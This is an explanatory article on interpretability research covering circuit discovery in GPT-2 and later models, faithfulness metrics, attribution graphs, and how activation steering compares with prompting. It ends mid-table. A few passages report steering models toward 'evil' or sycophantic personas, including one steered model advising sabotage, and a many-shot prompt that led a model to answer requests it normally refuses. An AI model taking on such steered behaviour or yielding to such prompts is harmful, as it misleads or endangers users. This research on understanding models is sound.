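"Interpretability in the Wild" traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper starts at the output and works backwards. Patching each head's direct path to the logits showed that three heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed the output strongly towards the right name. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. The paper then finds the heads that determine where these three attend, and the heads that those depend on. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

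| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this word |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Signal the repeat by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Read the signal at the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
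| Name mover heads | Last word | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Last word | Attend to a name and make it less likely |
| Backup name mover heads | Last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on consists more of where the first "John" stood than of which name it was.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone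 could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. Their account also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first are removed.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads now writing the name and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others did related things, such as attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

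The effect also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one layer of attention heads is ablated in a large language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for ablating single heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data, and found that it was common in later layers but incomplete.

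Ranking components by patching them separately can be misleading when a circuit has backup heads. In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of only 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for their backups. The main heads' effect looks small because the backups compensate when those heads are patched. When the calculation also held some later components at their original values to stop them from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

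### How faithful is a circuit?

To test a finished circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept a logit difference of 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so a close score does not prove that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the results differed by as much as 3.09.

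More recent work usually subtracts what the model scores with every component ablated, known as the empty circuit:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. Take Wang and colleagues' scores and suppose that the empty circuit scores 0.56. Faithfulness is then

$$f(C) = \frac{3.10 - 0.56}{3.56 - 0.56} = \frac{2.54}{3.00} \approx 0.85$$

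A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on average, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can go above 1 if ablation removes components that made the right answer less likely, and below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that scored 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box.

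The formula becomes unstable when the empty circuit scores almost as well as the full model. If the empty circuit in the example scored 3.46, the denominator would be 0.10 and the same circuit's faithfulness would be −3.6. An error of 0.05 in the circuit's logit difference would then move faithfulness by 0.5, compared with less than 0.02 before. The two reference scores can be this close if the changed prompts hardly affect the answer. Checking them before interpreting the ratio helps catch the problem.

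### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search over connections. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can treat each earlier component's contribution to a later component's input as a separate connection, or edge. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing one edge at a time with its value from the changed prompt. If the output hardly changes, ACDC leaves the edge out. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

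Testing every edge is expensive. Méloux and colleagues put the cost of exact patching at two runs per edge and prompt, so 30,000 edges and 1,000 prompts would take 60 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together with gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$S(u \to v) \approx (a_u' - a_u)\cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial z_v}$$

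where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and changed prompts, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. Running the model on both prompts gives the outputs, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every edge.

EAP assumes that the output changes linearly. Suppose $Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$ and patching raises $z$ from 1 to 4. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at $z=1$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At $z = 1$, 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 1.8, close to the true effect.

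Another approach learns a mask that gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its clean value the edge keeps. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible. Unlike methods that score each edge separately, this one accounts for how edges act together.

All of these methods usually need matched pairs of clean and changed prompts. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding, testing and altering circuits, such pairs are hard to write, which has kept the field on a small set of standard tasks. The method in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need them. It computes gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt, averages them to reduce the effect of wording, and looks for directions that the averages share across prompts. On GPT-2 small, its top-ten lists contained only heads from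 the known IOI circuit. The method still needs a set of prompts for the task, and Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in data or settings can yield very different circuits.

### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of attention heads shows where the model computes something, but a whole MLP block is too large a unit to explain much. Attribution graphs use smaller units, the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to approximate an MLP block's output from the block's input. The transcoder does this by activating a few features from a large dictionary and adding up their directions.

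Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $f^{\ell}$ the list of feature values, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the approximate MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. When they replaced the small model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases.

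That is not close enough to explain a particular answer, so they make two corrections for the prompt under study. They add back the transcoder's errors, and they fix the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at the values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output on that prompt, and features now affect each other linearly. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

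$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the value of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ the total weight of all linear paths between them. The incoming edges add up to the target's value before the threshold. With a source feature at 4 and a weight of 0.5, for example, the edge contributes 2.

The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes, which researchers group and label by hand. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses ordinary single-layer transcoders, traces only the 7,500 most influential features. Arora and colleagues build circuits from the model's own neurons, which avoids training transcoders.

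For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel paths. One computes the last digit, 5, from the digits 6 and 9, and others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. The graph shows what information attention moved but not why, because the attention weights are fixed. Matching outputs on one prompt don't prove that the corrected model works the way the original does. Testing this requires changing the features in the original model.

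Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces these graphs for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, which hosts an interface for exploring the graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups.

### Silencing, boosting and replacing

If a component adds the vector $c$ to the residual stream $r$, multiplying its contribution by $M$ gives

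$$r' = r + (M-1)\,c$$

Multiplying a component's contribution $c$ by $M$ removes it when $M=0$, amplifies it when $M>1$, and reverses it when $M$ is negative. Activation patching instead replaces $c$ with the component's contribution on another prompt.

The activation in the steering example is $(0.5,-1,2)$, where the first coordinate is the logit of token A and the third is that of token B. If one head contributed $(0,0,1.5)$ of it, silencing that head leaves $(0.5,-1,0.5)$ and raises $P(A)$ from 0.18 to 0.50. Doubling the head's contribution instead lowers $P(A)$ to 0.05. Neither change has any effect on a prompt where the head adds nothing.

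By contrast, a steering vector of fixed strength $\alpha=1.5$ adds $(3,0,0)$ regardless of the head's output, and every later component receives the shifted state. Silencing a head also changes the stream for all later components, but it removes only what the head added. Altering a single edge has a narrower effect, because only one later component receives the changed value.

Ameisen and colleagues altered groups of features in the addition example by giving each feature the negative of its original value. When they negated the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one 9 plus 9 would give. By the same logic, negating the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results support the separation between the paths better than they support this exact account of the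 arithmetic. In these tests too, they fixed the attention weights at their original values.

A component may also serve other tasks, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how much patching a circuit damages the target task and subtract the average damage to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, patching the circuits found by one version of EAP-IG disabled four of five target tasks about as well as patching those found by the strongest methods. But on three of the five, it damaged other tasks more on average than the target, because the method tended to pick the same heads for each task. A circuit that explains a behaviour may also not be the best place to change it.

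### Which discovery methods work best?

The *MIB* benchmark compares methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. All of them test the model's choice of a single answer, not a written chain of reasoning. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges upwards, and *MIB* gives two summary scores:

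$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that favour the right answer, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is best. Circuits with a faithfulness of 2 at every size would have an excellent CPR of 2 and a poor CMD of 1.

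In Mueller and colleagues' original comparison, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between the two prompts' embeddings did best on average. Its CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Circuits made of whole components did worse than circuits made of edges. Exact patching of each edge did very well on GPT-2 small (0.02) but badly on Qwen2.5 0.5B (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method was slow, and that scoring each edge separately may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

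*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on *MIB*. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the highest CPR among the entries. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this approach scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another entry discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data. It did especially well on CMD (lower is better), except on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where it scored 0.45 and the best baseline scored 0.09.

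*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., September 2026) describes MAttr, which learns a single ranking of a model's components to work for circuits of every size. Each training step picks a circuit size at random, patches the components ranked below that cutoff, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. The paper reports an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

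An average of 5.6 is far above what a perfect copy of the model would score. The paper notes that faithfulness has no upper limit and that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, which work under nearly any ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just from circuits containing at least half the model. On a second measure, which rewards small circuits for keeping the right answer, MAttr either beat integrated gradients or came close behind.

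Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which patches several components at once and learns which sets matter. Across twelve model-task combinations, the sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. MAttr scored higher on CPR, mostly because its circuits outscored the full model, but also because its faithfulness rose at smaller circuit sizes.

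Researchers compared circuits of attention heads on five tasks in each of three models, using scores that give extra weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting.

| Method | Disables the behaviour when removed | Preserves the behaviour when kept alone | Damage to the target minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
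| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

MAttr nearly matches the best methods at preserving a behaviour, which is what it trains for, but does less well at disabling one selectively. JuntaLearner's main advantage over exact patching is speed on large models. On the slowest task with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

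## How does changing activations differ from changing the prompt?

A prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing activations. For every token, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much attention other tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. If someone adds "Always agree with the user" to a prompt, the model computes keys and values for the new tokens, and later tokens attend to them, which changes the later tokens' residual streams. Steering adds a vector directly to those streams. The two methods differ in which activations they change and by how much, and perhaps in which activations they can produce.

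### The intervention a prompt makes

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what an instruction does inside a model. They let the model write a response with the instruction in its prompt, then ran the same response through the model without the instruction. At each token $i$ of the response, the prompt's own intervention is

$$\Delta_i = h_i(\text{with instruction}) - h_i(\text{without instruction})$$

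Because the response is the same in both runs, the difference comes only from the instruction.

Suppose the activation at one token is $(3.5,-1,2)$ with the instruction and $(0.5,-1,2)$ without it. The instruction adds $(3,0,0)$, which is what the steering vector $v=(2,0,0)$ from the earlier example adds at a strength of 1.5. At the next token the instruction might add only $(0.2,0,0)$, a strength of 0.1. A constant steering vector has the same strength at both tokens. The average, 0.8, is too weak for the first and too strong for the second.

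Prompting would therefore be equivalent to adding a constant steering vector at a given layer if all the $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the lengths differ. Their plots of the interventions for sycophancy prompts in Llama 3.2 3B show strong changes at some tokens and almost none at others. The strongest changes tended to fall on sentence markers and at points where the response could become more or less sycophantic. Other traits and models showed similar variation.

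Isolating each layer's contribution showed that in some layers the instruction had almost no effect beyond the first few tokens of the question. These layers alternated with others where it affected many more tokens.

### Replacing a prompt with a learned intervention

If the strength varies in a regular way, a small model might be able to predict it. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models keep the single direction $v$ but compute a separate strength for each token from its activation:

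$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h_i + c)\,v$$

The vector $w$ and the number $c$ are learned along with $v$, and the user can still set the overall strength $\alpha$. A token gets a push of $3\alpha v$ if $w\cdot h_i + c$ is 3, and no push if it is negative. One reason to expect this to work is that how much an instruction affects a token depends on the dot product between a query, computed from the token's own activation, and the instruction's keys. The learned $w$ can stand in for those keys.

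To train a PSR model, Heyman and Vandeputte first collected responses the model wrote with the instruction, and discarded those that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. They then removed the instruction and adjusted the intervention to bring the activations as close as possible to those of the prompted run. The intervention can instead be trained to make the collected responses more likely, without matching activations. Either version can act at one layer or at all layers.

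In tests on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), each steering method's strength was set so that its text was as coherent as the text from prompting. The table gives the average score out of 100 for how strongly the responses showed the trait. All the steering methods in the table except the difference of means were trained to match activations.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
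|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Choosing a strength for each token helps a lot when steering one layer. When steering every layer, constant vectors do almost as well, so most of the advantage over ordinary steering must come from the training and the extra layers.

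On *AXBENCH*, which scores steering from 0 to 2, the all-layer PSR model scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting and 0.178 and 0.322 for the difference of means. PSR imitates prompting, but its higher scores do not come purely from that imitation, because a stronger language model wrote the example responses for *AXBENCH*. On the 2B model, the PSR responses expressed the concept more strongly but were less relevant to the user's request.

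PSR did less well on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions such as avoiding commas or answering in JSON. The all-layer version, trained on the likelihood of responses, followed 71.9 percent of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 85.7 percent for prompting. This version beat prompting on only one of four models. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector trained for "multiple sections" cannot represent. When such instructions were excluded, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. For several kinds of instruction, training also barely reduced the mismatch with the prompted activations, which suggests that the first assumption fails there too and one direction is not enough. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions but not yet full system prompts, the standing instructions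 that a developer places before a conversation.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely steering reproduces a prompt's effect on activations by dividing the size of the mismatch by the size of the prompt's effect. An unsteered model scores 1 and a perfect copy scores 0. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer PSR model matched the original prompt more closely from layer 10 onwards than other prompts asking for the same trait did. Constant steering at one layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers, because the model's later computation had turned a uniform change into something more like the uneven effect of a prompt.

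Learned vectors can closely match the prompted activations without showing how the prompt works. The all-layer PSR model and the constant vectors both came close to those activations, but their vectors at the same layer pointed in quite different directions.

### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared how prompting and steering affect a model's behaviour. They treat a model as believing in a concept, such as a persona, to some degree, and measure that belief by the probability of an answer that fits the persona. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a belief equal its log-odds before any evidence (the prior) plus a term for the evidence. In their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence and steering changes the prior.

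The argument for steering uses the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear probe $w\cdot h + c$ gives the log-odds of the concept, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes them by $\alpha\,w\cdot v$, which is the same amount for every input. Examples in the prompt also push the log-odds up, but with diminishing returns. Together this gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{k}$$

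where $p$ is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, $\alpha$ the steering strength and $N$ the number of examples in the prompt. The constant $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ and $\gamma$ measure how much steering and examples matter, and $k$ is an exponent below 1.

To see how the two combine, take the invented values $b=-4$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $k=0.5$.

| | No steering | Steering at $\alpha=1$ |
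|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 9 examples | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The nine examples add 3 to the log-odds and steering adds 2, whether or not the other is present. But steering raises the probability by 10 percentage points without the examples and by 46 points with them, because its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. This is why a small change to a prompt can suddenly change a steered model's behaviour.

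The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b+a\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{1/k}$$

With the same invented values, this takes 16 examples without steering, 4 at $\alpha=1$, and 36 at $\alpha=-1$.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas the model rarely adopts, such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions, answered as the persona would, followed by a new question. They steered with CAA vectors at 29 strengths. They fitted the four constants for each persona, then predicted the model's answers at strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the real probabilities at 0.98. The correlation was about as high for two other models of similar size and for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped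 sentiment labels for financial news, and 0.87 for personas the model already favoured.

The formula fails at large steering strengths. The probability of a fitting answer drifts towards one half, even after many examples, so the model stops distinguishing between the answers rather than becoming more certain. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini.

These results show that steering and examples can replace each other within a certain range, at least on average and for one-word answers, but not that they change the activations in the same way. Because Bigelow and colleagues measured one-word answers, their experiments could not detect the variation across a response that Heyman and Vandeputte found. In another experiment, Bigelow and colleagues made steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. The vectors' direction changed abruptly when they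 added the first example, and the new vectors steered less well than the original when scaled to the same length. Neither result would be expected if examples simply pushed activations further along the original direction.

### Can any prompt produce a steered activation?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that there is almost never a prompt that produces exactly the same activations as steering. "Non-surjective" means that the function from prompts to the activations they produce doesn't reach every point in its target space.

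A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. The activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Suppose activations had one dimension and prompts could produce only 0.13, 0.58 and 0.91. Adding 0.2 would give 0.33, 0.78 and 1.11, which no prompt could produce.

Counting alone doesn't settle the matter, because a steering vector comes from the model's own activations and might happen to equal the exact gap between two of them. To rule this out, the proof takes a steered prompt $s$ and any other prompt $s'$, and defines

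$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h_{s'}(\Theta) - \tilde h_s(\Theta)\rVert^2$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights, $h_{s'}$ is the natural activation on $s'$, and $\tilde h_s$ is the steered activation on $s$. The function is zero only if the two match. For networks with smooth non-linear functions, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights land in it with probability zero. One example of weights for which $g$ isn't zero therefore completes the argument, and Mishra and colleagues construct one.

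They prove this for random vectors and for differences of means. They also prove that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next. To extend the result from random weights to trained ones, they rely on earlier work on how gradient descent changes such functions. For differences of means, they assume that the texts used to compute the vector vary in length and don't all share a token at any position. They consider this true of all practical sets of texts, but prompts in a chat format usually start and end with the same tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, because the proof uses the assumption only to rule out special coincidences.

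The theorem concerns exact equality between real numbers, so it applies even at a steering strength of one billionth, which would have no practical effect on the output. It doesn't measure how far a steered activation is from the nearest natural one, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

Their experiments address distance more directly by using SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. On three models with at most about 1 billion parameters, SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token.

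In one experiment, researchers steered Llama 3.2 1B with a vector for an "evil" persona and asked it how to get ahead quickly in a career. The steered model advised sabotaging other people. The researchers then used SipIt to find the token with the closest natural activations at each position. The steered activations were far from any natural ones, and the search returned the original question word for word. Without steering, the model answered that question with advice about setting goals and building a network. SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not have found a longer prompt that asks for the persona.

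### The same behaviour from different activations

For many purposes, a prompt doesn't need to reproduce the steered activation exactly. In the three-dimensional example, steering gave the activation $(3.5,-1,2)$ and a probability of 0.82 for token A. A prompt that produced $(3.5,7,2)$ would give the same probability, because the second coordinate has no effect on either logit. In a real model, many differences between activations may also have little effect on the next token.

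Mishra and colleagues put the text of a steered response into the prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model reproduced the response word for word, but its activations at those words differed from the steered ones. This shows only that different activations can lead to the same text, since the prompt had to contain the response.

A more natural test prompted the unsteered model with up to 64 examples of the steered model answering requests that it would normally refuse. With 32 or more examples, the unsteered model also began to answer such requests, but its activations moved further from the steered model's as the number of examples grew. Mishra and colleagues infer that prompting and steering reach a similar result by different means. They may be right, but any long prefix changes the activations of the text after it, so the growing distance is weak evidence about the mechanism.

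Their theorem is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' unified belief account, although they present it as a challenge. In that account, only the value of $w\cdot h + c$ matters, and many different activations give the same value. The theorem rules out the stronger claim that some set of examples would reproduce the full internal effect of a steering vector.

In the opposite direction, from prompts to steering, Zhu and Zhu proved that an exact match is possible for a small part of the computation. A head's output is an average of values, weighted by attention. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, the rest of the context has weight 4 and value 1, and someone adds a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6. The output becomes

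$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 6}{1+4+3} = 3$$

Without the prompt token, changing the existing token to have weight 4 and value 5 would give the same output, since $(4\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 1)/8 = 3$. Steering can do this if some direction changes the token's key without changing its value.

The match holds for one head, one layer and one reading token, with all other activations fixed. Another reading token might give the prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 3. The steered token would then need weight 2 and value 4, but its value is still 5. Adding more prompt tokens or steering more positions makes the match harder to keep, and on OLMo 3 7B the error tended to grow as either number increased. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering can imitate a prompt exactly throughout a model.

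Mishra and colleagues warn that even if researchers can produce a behaviour by steering, users may not be able to produce it by prompting. The theorem doesn't show that no prompt would work, and only tests with prompts can settle the question.

### Why steering builds up over a conversation

The effects of prompts and steering vectors also change differently as a conversation gets longer. An instruction at the start shares the model's attention with everything that follows. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 50-token instruction would get half of it in a 100-token context and 2.5 percent in a 2,000-token context. Real attention is uneven, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, found that prompted personas drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation in models such as Llama 2 70B, and linked this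 to declining attention to the prompt.

A language model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has processed in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the keys and values in later layers, and the altered versions go into the cache. A problem with ordinary steering is that new tokens attend to these altered keys and values and also receive the vector directly.

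Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over 1,000 tokens and copies their average shift. Early in the conversation, when 200 of those tokens come from steered replies, it passes on $0.2\,\alpha v$. Later, when 800 do, it passes on $0.8\,\alpha v$. Each new token gets this shift in addition to the full $\alpha v$ added to it directly, and the next layer can copy the larger total again. A strength that works well for the first reply may therefore be too high for the tenth.

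*Improving Activation Steering*, a summary of the 2026 paper *Prompt–Activation Duality*, calls this KV-cache contamination and proposes steering the attention output instead. The method, Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD), records what a system prompt contributes to attention and adds that contribution when the prompt is absent. A gate varies the strength of the addition from token to token. This change is smaller than the one an ordinary steering vector makes, and it enters where the prompt's effect would, so later computation can process it as usual.

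In tests of personas on Qwen2.5 7B, coherence fell over the conversation by an average of 18.6 points with ordinary steering and 1.9 points with GCAD. Expression of the trait at the tenth turn was 78.0 percent with ordinary steering and 93.1 percent with GCAD. Prompting alone stayed coherent in the same test, so the length of the conversation can't explain the decline. The decline could come from the altered keys and values or from the odd text that the model has already written. A steered conversation contains both, so the comparison with prompting can't separate them. Running the same text through the model without steering would separate them by rebuilding a clean cache.

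*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) similarly describes how the effects of steering build up across layers and tokens. To avoid this buildup, it proposes changing the stored keys and values of one token, once, after the model has read the prompt. Later tokens attend to the changed entry much as they would to an instruction, and the method makes no further changes.

Two other papers from 2026 explain the damage differently. *Don't Lose Focus* attributes it to attention moving away from tokens the model needs. Protecting attention to those tokens cut the loss of general ability by a factor of five to seven while keeping over 95 percent of the steering effect. *Steering at the Source* suggests that the residual stream is too broad a target because it combines the output of many components. It identifies just three attention heads that control persona and style.

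Evidence also suggests that one can keep steering the residual stream if the vector contains little unrelated content. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts in their data. They then keep only the part that lies in directions where the target concept varies more than the others do. In a test where about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics, this removed most of the unwanted topic from the vector.

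They also tested 20-turn conversations, scoring fluency and expression of the concept jointly. Their method held a score of 80 percent and eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. It adds its vector to the residual stream at every generated token, so it alters the cache just as CAA does. Stored activations can explain why steering accumulates, but whether the conversation deteriorates seems to depend on what the vector encodes besides the concept.

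## Does steering control behaviour as well as prompting does?

Researchers can compare prompts with steering vectors by using both for the same target and scoring the model's answers. Prompting has scored higher in most of these comparisons. Its lead depends on how researchers make the vector and, even more, on how exact the target is.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues built *AXBENCH* because earlier benchmarks tried only a few steering methods on small tasks. They took the concepts from the labels of SAE features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, ranging from single words to subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o mini generated 72 responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model generated 72 ordinary responses for contrast.

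For the test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

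The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question has scores of 2, 2 and 0, so it gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

For the prompting condition, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* later repeated the procedure and reports an average prompt length of 93 tokens.

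| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Each figure is an average over two layers of the model, each with its own list of concepts. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, while LoReFT trains an edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it doesn't change the weights, so one could equally call it an elaborate form of steering. The gap between steering and fine-tuning would then look smaller.

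The larger model followed prompts much better than the smaller one, which raised the prompting score by half. The best steering vector scored no higher on the larger model.

SAE features did badly even compared with the simplest vectors. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to the features' automatically generated labels, which tend to describe particular tokens instead of broader ideas.

### Better vectors

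The plain trained vector that came last in *AXBENCH* turned out to have been badly trained. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* used the same training objective but multiplied the vector by a random strength at each training step and searched more thoroughly for good settings. It compared the resulting vector with RePS, which learns from pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without.

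| | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
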